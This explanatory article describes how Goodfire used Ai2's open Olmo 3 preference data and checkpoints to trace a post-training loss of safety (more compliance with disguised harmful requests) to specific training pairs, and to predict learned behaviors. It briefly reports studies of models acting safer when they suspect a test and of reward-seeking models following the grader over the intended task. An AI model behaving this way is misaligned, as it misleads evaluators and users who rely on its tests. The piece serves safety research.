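# How Goodfire Used Ai2's Open Post-Training Stack to Trace Unwanted Model Behavior

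## What did Goodfire and Ai2 report, and what is preference training?

In a post on 9 September, Ai2 (2026) described how Goodfire, an outside company, had used Ai2's published data and models to trace a language model's unwanted behavior to the training examples that caused it. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, is a nonprofit research institute. Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. The behavior came from preference training, a late stage in building a chatbot, in which a developer shows the model two responses to the same request and trains it to favor one of them.

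Goodfire had published the research three months earlier, on 11 June 2026, in a technical paper and a shorter post. The paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), sets out the method and the experiments. The shorter post, *Predictive Data Debugging*, covers the same work in plainer language and gives the method its name. Ai2's post adds comments from two of the researchers, Leon Bergen and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, but no new experiments.

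Ai2 credits Goodfire with three results. Goodfire used the preference data to predict which behaviors the training would strengthen or weaken, before any full training run. Preference training had made Olmo, Ai2's family of language models, more capable in general but also more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Goodfire traced this loss of safety to individual examples in the data that rewarded such compliance. It also tested changes to the data and the training that were meant to reverse the loss and keep the gains in capability.

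The two organizations describe these results differently. Ai2 writes that Goodfire traced "part of" the safety loss. Goodfire goes further and says that training on the repaired data improves both safety and performance. It also reports a prediction accuracy of R² = 0.9, the figure for the better of the paper's two prediction methods. In the summary at the top of its post, Goodfire promises to predict what reinforcement learning (RL) will do to a model, but the preference training in the paper used direct preference optimization (DPO), a different and simpler technique.

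Both organizations benefit if readers view the work favorably. Ai2 promotes fully open models, and its post presents the work as evidence of what openness makes possible. Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a commercial product for designing models, and its post invites readers to sign up for early access. Goodfire also designed and ran the tests of its own method. But Ai2 publicly admitted that its own dataset taught models to comply with harmful requests, which it would have little reason to do if that were untrue. Outsiders can also check the results by downloading the same data and models and repeating the training.

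### From text predictor to assistant

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The developer first trains it on a very large amount of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, until it predicts well. The resulting base model can continue a document plausibly, but it needs further training, called post-training, to become a dependable assistant.

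Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe three stages of post-training for the version of the model meant for ordinary conversation:

1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses.
2. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse responses.
3. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, for example by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against a set of tests. For open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer, another language model does the grading.

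Preference training improved the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model's scores in mathematics and chat. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the model scored 65.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 79.6 after preference training and 87.3 at the end of training. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares chat responses, its score roughly doubled during preference training, from 21.8 to 43.3, and then slipped to 40.9. A developer who discovers that this stage has a bad side effect will therefore want to repair the stage rather than skip it.

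During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Goodfire mostly compares the checkpoints from just before and just after preference training. To compare their behavior, a researcher gives both checkpoints the same prompts and collects their responses, called rollouts. A model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has assigned, so the same prompt can produce different rollouts, and researchers have to measure how often a behavior occurs across many of them. Goodfire's experiments stop before the reinforcement learning stage, so they don't test whether that stage would undo the side effects or deepen them.

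### What one preference pair does to a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. Bhalla and colleagues reproduce a pair from Dolci, Ai2's set of about 260,000 pairs, in which a user complains that nobody ever explains what a photon is. The chosen response opens by calling the user's frustration justified and the concern "profoundly valid", then promises a clear definition grounded in physics. The rejected response gives a one-sentence definition, then praises its own accuracy and concision. The pair doesn't include a reason for preferring the first response. For many pairs in Dolci, no person chose between the responses; Ai2 used a large model's response as the chosen one and a small model's as the rejected one.

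What the model learns depends on the contrast between the two responses. Ettinger and colleagues showed this with an early version of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Training it further to imitate only the chosen responses lowered the average to 64.5, while training it on pairs of the same kind of chosen responses and much worse ones raised the average to 72.9. So a developer cannot judge a preference dataset by the quality of the chosen responses alone.

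Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a shortcut. Under the older approach, a developer trained a separate reward model to score responses, then trained the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from its starting point. The best possible solution to that second step has a known formula, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the reward, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point.

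The formula also works in reverse. If π₀ is the starting model and π the trained one, the reward for a response must have been β log(π/π₀), plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. In a comparison between two responses to one prompt, the extra term cancels. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, because the language model's own probabilities already imply a reward. For each pair, define

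Δ = log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

This is how much more the model has raised the chosen response than the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, known as the reference model. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and σ(βΔ) can be read as the probability that the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one under the model's implied rewards.

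As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two photon answers are shortened to 60 tokens for the chosen one and 20 for the rejected one. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −60 and −15, and β is 0.1. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so Δ is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Partway through training, the model's log-probabilities are −57 and −17. The chosen response has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 2, so Δ is 5, βΔ is 0.5, and the loss has fallen to about 0.47.

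To see how hard the pair still pushes on the model, differentiate the loss with respect to Δ. The result is −β σ(−βΔ). The pull of a pair is thus proportional to σ(−βΔ), which is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the model learns the pair:

| State of the pair | Δ | βΔ | Loss | Pull, σ(−βΔ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model has moved the wrong way | −10 | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
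| The example above | 5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Pair well learned | 30 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Only movement relative to the reference affects the loss. In the example, the loss falls even though the rejected answer, partly because it is shorter, remains far more probable than the chosen one. Only the difference between the two movements matters, so Δ would also be 5 if the chosen answer had lost 2 and the rejected one had lost 7. A falling loss therefore shows little more than that the model now separates the two responses better.

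In Ai2's recipe, Ettinger and colleagues divide each log-ratio by the length of its response and set β to 5. For the photon pair, this gives a margin of 5 × (3/60 + 2/20) = 0.75, instead of 0.5 in the plain version, and a pull of 0.32. The chosen answer's gain makes up a third of this margin, compared with three fifths in the plain version, because the same change in log-probability counts for more in the shorter, rejected response.

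### Why the data are hard to debug

Preference training changes the probability of the whole response. The chosen response in the photon pair contains both physics and flattery, so training on that pair makes both more likely. One pair can't separate the two, and whether the rest of the dataset does depends on what the other pairs have in common.

Suppose that in 100 pairs, only one of the two responses has bold headings, and that this response was chosen in 60 pairs and rejected in 40. The 60 pairs push the model toward bold headings and the 40 push it away, so the net push is toward them, even though none of the labels had anything to do with headings. Over a large dataset, differences unrelated to being chosen tend to cancel out, while those that correlate with being chosen add up, whether or not anyone intended to reward them. Bhalla and colleagues express this by writing the reward as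 a sum of terms, one for each concept that a response might display. The developer wants some of these terms, and others are in the sum only because they correlate with the labels.

Length is a well-documented case. Language models that act as judges tend to prefer longer answers, and large models write longer answers than small ones, so both of Ai2's main ways of making pairs favored length. Before any filtering, according to Ettinger and colleagues, the chosen response was longer by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the pairs labeled by a judge model, and by at least 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs that matched a large model against a small one. Models trained on such data become wordy, so Ai2 capped the difference at 100 tokens in the conversational parts of the dataset. The cap lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks by some points at that stage, but in informal tests Ai2's staff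 almost always preferred the more concise model.

Ai2 could make that repair because it already suspected that length was a problem and length is easy to measure. Flattery is harder to measure, and developers would not think to test for many other patterns. For example, one group of Dolci pairs that Goodfire found rewards fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Developers usually train a model, run a set of tests and look at the scores. If a score has dropped, Goodfire points out, the developer has to guess which of 260,000 pairs caused it. Reading them all at one minute each would take more than 4,300 hours, about two years of full-time work, and a tendency that shows up in 60 pairs out of 100 is hard to notice by reading. The developer could instead remove a group of pairs and train again, but they would first have to suspect that group, and testing each guess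 would require another training run.

### Activations and directions

Goodfire addresses this by measuring how chosen and rejected responses differ in the model's internal representations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that Goodfire also trained on Ai2's data, each list has 4,096 numbers. Each list can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and researchers have found that certain directions in this space correspond to recognizable concepts.

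Refusal matters most here. To find its direction, Bhalla and colleagues ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model from before preference training. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, averaged them within each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They then scaled the difference to length one to get the refusal direction. If activations had only two dimensions, averages of (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones would differ by (3, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0). A token with activations (2.5, 7) would then score 2.5 for refusal, the size of its component along that direction. The researchers gave each response the highest score among its tokens. Comparing the scores of the two responses in a pair indicates whether the label favors refusing or complying.

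A direction found this way captures whatever distinguished the two groups of prompts, which might include more than refusal. Preference labels have the same problem on a larger scale. One way to check the direction is steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the model's activations as the model writes. When Bhalla and colleagues did this, refusals became more or less frequent depending on the multiple they used, which is good evidence that the direction influences refusal.

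The method requires someone to name the concept in advance and collect examples of it. For concepts nobody has thought to name, Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of separate features.

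## What did Ai2's open release let Goodfire do?

Many developers publish a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but keep the training data private. Meta did this with Llama 3.1. A researcher who has the weights can sample responses, record activations, steer the model or train it further. But if the model gives dangerous instructions it should have withheld, the researcher can't look up the training examples that rewarded this. Often they also can't tell which stage of training was responsible, because the developer has kept the checkpoints between stages private.

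Ai2 publishes much more. When Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 in November 2025, they included the data for every stage of training, intermediate checkpoints, the training code and logs, and the code for testing the results. The release is complete enough for others to rebuild the base model. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes training the 7-billion-parameter version from scratch on Google's chips and matching Ai2's results on held-out data. Ai2's team co-wrote the paper, so this was not a fully independent check.

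Few research groups could afford to do the same with a larger model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost $2.75 million. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about 9. A researcher who starts from the checkpoint just before preference training avoids most of this expense.

Goodfire worked at this late point in the process. It needed Ai2's preference pairs, the SFT checkpoints, the DPO recipe and the tests.

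### How Ai2 made the preference pairs

Dolci contains 259,922 preference pairs. Ettinger and colleagues made about 125,000 of them by a method called delta learning. They gave each prompt to two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the first more than fifty times the size of the second. They labeled the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, whatever the responses contained.

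For about 125,000 more pairs, several models answered each prompt and a GPT model from OpenAI judged the answers. Ai2 designed this procedure to keep a clear quality difference between the chosen and rejected responses. The remaining 10,000 pairs contain multi-turn conversations.

Delta learning may teach more than Ai2 intended. This is an inference from how Ai2 built the pairs, not a measured result. The label records only which model wrote the response, so training rewards anything the large model does more often than the small one. That includes getting the arithmetic right, but also habits of formatting and tone, and any difference in how readily the two models comply with harmful requests.

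Suppose the small model refuses 30% of disguised harmful requests and the large one independently refuses 10% (these numbers are invented). Then in 27% of the pairs with such prompts, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, while the reverse happens in only 7%. Training on these pairs would push a model toward complying, although nobody had decided that complying was better. If the large model refused more, the same procedure would push toward refusing. Both Qwen models are public, so anyone could test this by giving them the harmful prompts in Dolci and counting the refusals.

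The pairs that GPT judged have a different weakness. Their labels can reflect the judge model's biases, such as the bias toward long answers that Ai2 had to correct.

### Reading the pairs and changing them

Bhalla and colleagues ran 259,842 pairs from the dataset through a model, leaving out those with an empty response, and recorded which features were active in each response. When the statistics showed a suspicious group of pairs, they could read the prompts and both responses. Lubana told Ai2 that the team could trace changes in behavior back to the data because it had access to individual responses.

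Goodfire needed the rejected responses too, because DPO trains a model on the contrast between the two responses in a pair. If the chosen response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, training rewards compliance, but if both comply, it may reward only better writing.

Goodfire also altered the data. In one set of experiments, it replaced 13,680 pairs, about 5% of the dataset, with pairs that rewarded a habit it chose, such as working the word "goblin" into explanations. It had to rewrite about 87,000 of the SFT responses too, because preference training has difficulty strengthening a habit that the model almost never shows. Because Goodfire had planted each habit, it knew the cause and could check whether its proposed fixes removed the effect.

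### Rerunning one stage of training

The SFT checkpoint is the starting point for preference training, the reference model for DPO and the baseline for each comparison of behavior. In the safety experiments, Bhalla and colleagues also used a frozen copy of it to score every response in the dataset for refusal before training began, so the scores stayed fixed while the model changed. Scores computed from the model in training could have changed with its internal representations as well as with the text.

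The open recipe let Goodfire run DPO on the unaltered pairs to get a baseline, then run it again from the same checkpoint with one change, such as removing some pairs or adding a term to the loss. If the two models behave differently, the change is the likely cause, provided the difference is larger than the variation between identical runs. Comparing finished models from two developers gives much weaker evidence, because those models differ in data, size and training methods.

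Bergen told Ai2 that his team could alter one component and measure the effect against Ai2's official Olmo checkpoints. Goodfire did use Ai2's own SFT checkpoints, but its baseline DPO models were reproductions it had made of Ai2's. A reproduction is the better baseline for judging a fix, because the repaired model and the baseline then come from the same setup. It also means that Goodfire measured the safety loss in its own copies of Olmo. Anyone can download Ai2's released models and test whether they lost exactly as much.

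Goodfire departed from Ai2's settings in the experiments with planted habits, where it set β in the DPO loss to 2 instead of Ai2's 5. It used the same value with and without each fix, so the comparisons between those runs are still fair.

### What the tests measure

Goodfire used OLMES, Ai2's open test suite, to measure general capability. The accuracy figure in Bhalla and colleagues is the plain average of 17 tasks. Ten are mathematics tasks, seven of them parts of the MATH benchmark and three smaller sets of problems. The other seven are logic puzzles, reading and reasoning questions from exams such as the LSAT, and difficult science questions.

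This is a narrower definition of capability than Ai2 used when it built the model. Ettinger and colleagues also tested programming, factual recall, the ability to follow detailed instructions, and chat. None of the 17 tasks covers these directly, so a fix could make a model worse at programming without changing Goodfire's accuracy figure.

To measure safety, Goodfire ran 11 tests from another public Ai2 package. Most of them consist of harmful requests, many written as jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Six of the 11 are versions of one benchmark, HarmBench, and Goodfire averages these into one number so that they don't dominate the result. The overall safety score is the average of five numbers. Four of them rise only when the model refuses harmful requests. The fifth comes from XSTest, which also includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such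 as how to kill a process on a computer.

A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would get full marks on four of the five numbers and so score at least 80 out of 100 overall. The researchers therefore also report benign compliance, the share of harmless requests that a model answers, and the study's safety scores mean little without it.

### Which models Goodfire tested

Most of the experiments used a Meta model, although Ai2 presents the work as a study of Olmo. Bhalla and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's 2.15 million SFT examples and then on the preference pairs. They used Olmo only in the safety study, along with a larger Llama model trained with Tulu 3, an older Ai2 post-training recipe with its own data.

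| Model | SFT checkpoint | Preference data | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained by Goodfire on Dolci | Dolci, 259,922 pairs | Planted habits, predictions, formatting, safety, narrow behaviors |
| Olmo 3 7B | Ai2's official checkpoint | Dolci, 259,922 pairs | Safety |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Ai2's official checkpoint | Dolci, 259,922 pairs | Safety |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ai2's Tulu 3 checkpoint | Tulu 3, about 337,000 pairs | Safety |

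The "narrow behaviors" are ones that appear only with particular kinds of prompt. Examples include flattering users who ask about physics and inventing links to support services.

Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so most of Goodfire's work required open post-training data but not a fully open model. This makes it easier to repeat than Ai2's account suggests. If a developer released only the preference pairs and the recipe, researchers could apply them to any base model and do much of the same analysis.

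The choice of models also limits what each result shows. In the safety study, Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B are close in size and share their preference data but come from different base models. If both become less safe, the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to Olmo's pretraining. Results from the 70-billion-parameter model are harder to interpret because it differs from the small Llama in size, SFT data and preference data. They can show that the problem and the fixes are not limited to Dolci, but not how much model size matters.

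The predictions and the narrow behaviors have no such comparison. Ai2 writes that preference training made Olmo more willing to write the fan fiction about the pond, but Bhalla and colleagues measured this change in Llama 3.1 8B. Olmo trained on the same preference pairs, so it may well have changed similarly, but how much a model learns from a small group of pairs also depends on what it could already do. The claim about Olmo is a reasonable guess, and someone could check it in an afternoon by giving the relevant prompts to Ai2's two checkpoints.

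Ai2's more important claim, that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, doesn't have this problem, because the safety study included two Olmo models. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a similar change in the values that Olmo 3 7B expressed over the course of post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. The researchers also predicted the changes during DPO from the dataset alone, using differences between the activations for chosen and rejected responses. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741, where 1 would mean that the prediction put every value in the right order. This is evidence that Dolci's effects on Olmo itself are predictable, although it concerns broad values and not behaviors as specific as the fan fiction.

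### Later training stages and closed models

Ai2 reports that Goodfire regards fully open systems as "model organisms" for safety research. The phrase comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies or mice partly to learn about other species. As in biology, a finding about one system may not apply to others.

It may not even carry over to the next stage of the same model's training. Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, which can make them look safer in a test than they are in use. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a study from June 2026, used Ai2's checkpoints to find where in training this habit arises. The habit was almost absent in pretraining, at about 1%. Supervised fine-tuning increased it a lot, DPO nearly eliminated it, and reinforcement learning brought it back. Two versions of Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning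 model differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, which roughly doubled the habit.

Measuring this habit straight after DPO would have given a misleading picture of the finished model. Goodfire took its measurements at that point, but it studied chat models rather than reasoning models, and refusals may behave differently from this habit.

Carrying a finding from one developer's model to another's is harder still. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study conducted with OpenAI, examines models that learn to do whatever their grader rewards instead of the intended task. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, these models act the same as models that are doing the intended task. The researchers therefore trained a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and users or developers wanted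 another, then counted how often the model followed each. They repeated this on checkpoints from different stages of the reinforcement learning of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

Outsiders can't repeat that experiment on o3, because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026), a participant in an AI safety training course, tried it on Olmo 3 instead, using the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This could be because Olmo's training differs from o3's in some way that matters, such as its length or tasks, or because the replication departed from the original in some important detail. Other researchers can look into the second possibility, because vigji published the code, training documents and every test result, but looking into the first would require access to o3.

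The leading AI companies do not publish their preference data, so measurements on Olmo or Llama can't show whether that data lacks the faults Goodfire found in Dolci or has worse ones. A company could run the same analysis privately on its own preference pairs, starting from its own checkpoints, and might already do so. But outsiders couldn't check the results.

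## How can a dataset show in advance what a model will learn from it?

A model may learn any trait that distinguishes the chosen responses in a dataset from the rejected ones. Before preference training begins, Goodfire's researchers run the pairs through the SFT checkpoint and find the concepts that are active more often in one group of responses than in the other. If concepts related to refusing are active mostly in rejected responses, the researchers predict that the trained model will refuse less.

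A developer could look for the same differences in the text itself, for example by counting words. Bhalla and colleagues use activations because they want a list of concepts the model already has, and they think preference training mostly strengthens or weakens those concepts. A model may represent both "I can't help with that" and "Let's talk about something safer" as refusals, even though they have no words in common.

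### Breaking activations into features

Activations are hard to interpret directly because each number in a token's activations usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these numbers as a combination of features, each meant to correspond to one recognizable concept.

It does this in two steps. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of scores, one for each feature, and sets almost all of the scores to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few scores that remain. Each feature has its own direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its score and adds up the results. In slightly simplified notation, the equations in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of multilingual text generation, are:

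a = keep(Wh + b)

ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b′

Here h is the activations, a₁, a₂, … are the feature scores, d₁, d₂, … are the directions, and ĥ is the rebuilt h. The function "keep" sets all but the largest scores to zero. Training adjusts W, b, b′ and the directions to make ĥ as close to h as possible across a large body of text.

To see why the zeros matter, suppose that activations had only two numbers and the autoencoder had three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activations (1.2, 1.6) from the first two directions, with scores of 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone, with a score of 2. A limit on the number of active features favors using the third alone. Training therefore tends to give a combination of numbers that recurs in many texts its own direction, and these combinations are often concepts that a person can recognize.

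In their appendix, Bhalla and colleagues describe training an autoencoder on 750 million tokens. It has about 65,000 features, 16 for every number in the activations, and about 128 of them are active on any one token. The activations it rebuilt from these features accounted for 84% to 86% of the variation in the originals on text from its training sources, and 83% on Dolci's preference pairs, which were not in its training data. The features therefore describe Dolci almost as well as the text they were learned from. The method can't detect differences between chosen and rejected responses that exist only in the remaining 17% of the variation.

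The paper's main text and appendix describe the autoencoder differently. In the main text, its activations come from layer 24 of the model, and its training text comes from LMSYS, a collection of chatbot conversations, and FineWeb, a collection of web pages. In the appendix, the activations come from layer 20, and the text is 40% LMSYS and 60% the Pile, an older and more varied collection. The researchers may have trained two autoencoders, or one description may be out of date. Anyone reproducing the predictions would need to know which description is right, because the features an autoencoder finds depend on both the layer and the text.

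### How features get their labels

Training produces features but doesn't label them. A researcher can find out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, but doing this for 65,000 features would be tedious, so researchers usually have a language model do it. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), for example, put the passages that activated each feature into a standard prompt and had GPT-4o write a description. One feature, number 60427, responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respectful communication. Bhalla and colleagues used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, in much the same way.

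Such a label is a hypothesis based on a sample of text, and it can be too broad or too narrow. It describes the passages in which a feature is active, but the feature may do something different inside the model. Goodfire's statistics don't depend on the labels, so a bad label can't create a false difference between chosen and rejected responses. It can still mislead whoever interprets the results.

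Single features are also too narrow to describe most behaviors. An autoencoder may have one feature for bold text in Markdown and another for bold text in LaTeX, and a developer who wants to know whether a model will overuse bold text needs both. Bhalla and colleagues therefore combine features into clusters. They take the text on which they trained the autoencoder and note, for each sample, which features fire, meaning that their score is above zero. For every two features g and h, they then calculate the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one feature fired reveals about the other:

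MI(g, h) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum covers the four combinations of a and b, each of which is 1 if its feature fired and 0 if it did not. p is the share of samples with that combination. The researchers divide the result by √(H(g)H(h)), where H is the uncertainty about whether a single feature fires. Two features that always fire together score 1, and two that fire independently score 0. The researchers keep the strongest 1% of links between features and use a standard algorithm to find sets of features with many links among them. Discarding sets of fewer than four features leaves 814 clusters. One of these covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine and worship.

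### Sorting the pairs without looking at the labels

Bhalla and colleagues use the 814 feature clusters in what they call the feature-conditioned pipeline. They start from a concept that can appear in responses and look for where in the dataset the preference labels favor or disfavor it. This requires dividing the dataset into regions.

They first describe what each pair is about. Let c(i, g) be the share of tokens in the chosen response of pair i on which feature g fires, and r(i, g) the same share for the rejected response. For each feature cluster m, they add up these shares over all the features in the cluster:

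s(i, m) = Σ [c(i, g) + r(i, g)]

This gives every pair a list of 814 numbers. The researchers set aside the 12,993 pairs (5%) with the least feature activity and scale the other lists to the same overall magnitude, so that only the mix of concepts affects the grouping. They then sort the remaining 246,849 pairs into 512 topic groups using k-means, a common clustering method. The groups range from 28 to 2,025 pairs, with a median of 401. A language model writes a title, a description and keywords for each group based on 50 of its prompts.

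Because s adds the two responses together, swapping the chosen and rejected labels would not change it. This prevents a circular result. If the researchers had sorted pairs by how the chosen response differed from the rejected one, they would have found groups in which refusals almost always lost, but only because they had grouped the pairs by that difference. With Goodfire's sorting, a pair in which the chosen response refuses to describe violence can end up in the same group as a pair in which the rejected response refuses, so the researchers can learn something by counting which is more common.

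### Measuring which side the labels favor

To answer it, Bhalla and colleagues count a feature as present in a response if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens. They give feature g a score b of +1 if it is present only in the chosen response, −1 if it is present only in the rejected response, and 0 if it is present in both or neither. The signed score of a pair for a feature cluster is the average over the features in the cluster:

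u(i, m) = average of b(i, g) over all features g in cluster m

The score runs from −1 to 1. If the researchers had instead subtracted one firing rate from the other, a single stray firing in a long response would have affected the score, and large clusters would have had larger scores than small ones.

A feature needs to fire on fewer tokens to pass the 1% threshold in a short response than in a long one. In a response of fewer than 100 tokens, one token is enough, while a response of 500 tokens requires six. Nearly every feature that fires at all in a one-sentence refusal therefore counts as present. This probably makes refusals easier to detect, but it also lets a difference in length affect the score.

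The last step is to compare each topic group with the rest of the dataset. For topic group k and feature cluster m,

Δ(k, m) = (average of u inside the group) − (average of u over all other pairs)

A positive Δ means the labels favor the concept more in this group than elsewhere, and a negative Δ means they favor it less. The subtraction removes any bias shared across the whole dataset. For instance, if chosen responses are generally longer, many features may be more common in them for that reason alone.

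The subtraction also hides some lessons that a developer would want to know about. If bold headings are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones by the same margin in every group, Δ is zero everywhere, but training would still teach the model to use more bold headings. Finding such lessons requires the average of u over the entire dataset. Δ is better suited to finding where a lesson is concentrated.

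### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a feature cluster for refusing contains four features, and that a pair from a group about crime fiction has a chosen response of 400 tokens that complies and a rejected response of 12 tokens that refuses. The features fire on the following shares of tokens:

| Feature | Chosen response | Rejected response | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologizing | 0% | 25% | −1 |
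| Being unable to help | 0.5% | 17% | −1 |
| Citing a policy | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Suggesting something else | 3% | 8% | 0 |

The score u is the average of the last column, −0.5. If the labels were swapped, u would be +0.5 and the pair would still belong to the same topic group.

Suppose the group has 400 pairs. In 240 of them u is −0.5, in 80 it is +0.5, and in the other 80 it is 0. The average is (−120 + 40) / 400 = −0.2. If the average in the rest of the dataset is −0.05, Δ is −0.15. The labels work against refusing throughout the dataset, and more strongly in crime fiction.

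The researchers check whether such a difference could be noise with Welch's test, which divides Δ by its standard error:

z = Δ / √(variance inside / pairs inside + variance outside / pairs outside)

The variance inside this group is 0.16. If the variance outside is 0.04, the second term is negligible because almost 250,000 pairs are outside the group, so z is −0.15 / √(0.16 / 400) = −7.5. A difference of 7.5 standard errors would almost never arise by chance in a single test.

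A small effect can still have a large z. In a group of 2,000 pairs with a variance of 0.01, a Δ of only 0.02 would give a z of about 8.9. Bhalla and colleagues therefore split the dataset into even and odd rows, calculate Δ in each half, and by default rank findings by the smaller of the two effects rather than by z. If the halves of the crime fiction group gave −0.17 and −0.13, its rank would depend on 0.13. The researchers discard a finding if the halves have opposite signs, if the feature cluster has fewer than 10 features (as the one in this example does), or if the topic group has fewer than 25 pairs.

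There are 814 × 512 = 416,768 combinations of feature cluster and topic group, so some are bound to look interesting by chance. Requiring the effect to have the same sign in both halves of the data gives little protection, because the signs would match about half the time even if there were no real effect. Ranking by the smaller of the two effects gives more protection. But statistical significance matters less here than in most research. Pollsters test for it because they interview only a sample of a larger population. Here, the researchers measured the same pairs the model trains on, so even accidental patterns are part of its training data. The researchers don't know whether the model will learn those patterns, and they can't find out by testing the dataset alone.

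### Lessons tied to one kind of prompt

The topic groups depend on what the responses contain, so a single group can mix very different requests. This is a problem for behaviors that are good in one context and bad in another. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose chosen responses refuse more often than its rejected ones. A model trained on it learns caution if the prompts are dangerous, but learns to refuse too much if they are ordinary requests for advice. To distinguish these cases, the researchers built a second version of the method, the prompt-conditioned pipeline, which starts from the prompts.

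It uses two new sets of feature clusters. For the first set, the researchers group features that tend to be active in the same prompts, so each cluster represents a kind of request. For the second, they subtract each feature's activity in the rejected response from its activity in the chosen response, then group features whose differences rise and fall together across the dataset. Each of these clusters represents a way chosen responses tend to differ from rejected ones.

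For each kind of request, the researchers select the pairs whose prompts match it most strongly. They then calculate

Δ(k, m) = (average of u over the selected pairs) − (average of u over all other pairs)

In this pipeline, u is the average difference between the chosen and rejected responses over the features in response cluster m, measured in standard deviations from the average for the dataset. A large positive Δ leads to the prediction that when a prompt is of kind k, the model will learn to do more of m. Selecting pairs by prompt can't favor either response, because both answer the same prompt. The researchers again calculate an effect size and a z statistic, but they don't describe a split-half check for this pipeline.

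The results appear in an interactive viewer, and Goodfire has published a version for Dolci. In one example from the paper, the selected cluster contains requests for fiction about taboo or illegal subjects. The viewer lists typical prompts and the response concepts that the labels most favor and most discourage for them. A researcher can then open the individual pairs.

Looking at prompts can reveal changes that an average hides. Goodfire expected preference training to make the model flatter users more in general, but its tests showed almost no overall change. The prompt-conditioned pipeline pointed to flattery in answers to physics questions, and flattery did increase there. The feature-conditioned pipeline mostly found broader patterns, such as formatting, stock refusals, and a typical assistant's tone.

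Ai2 emphasizes that the method found the fan fiction about the pond without anyone first defining it as a behavior to monitor. That is true of the statistical step, but its output is a long ranked list of clusters with machine-written labels, and someone still has to notice that one of them describes a worrying behavior.

### Comparing predictions with trained models

Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by carrying out the training. They sampled responses to prompts from Dolci from Llama 3.1 8B before and after DPO, and ran the responses through the autoencoder. They then compared the actual change in each feature cluster with the change they had predicted from the preference pairs. The feature-conditioned pipeline achieved an R² of 0.9, and the prompt-conditioned pipeline achieved 0.58.

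R² is the share of the variation in the actual changes that a straight line based on the predictions can account for. The two figures correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.76. So feature clusters more common in chosen responses tended to become more common in the model's own writing after training, and those more common in rejected responses tended to become rarer. A model could instead have learned to separate chosen from rejected responses by some shortcut, without much change in how often most of these concepts appeared in its writing.

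The researchers attribute the prompt-conditioned pipeline's lower score to the small clusters it finds. Many cover only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may not be enough to change the model noticeably. Small clusters probably also make the actual changes harder to measure, since fewer of the sampled responses are relevant to each change.

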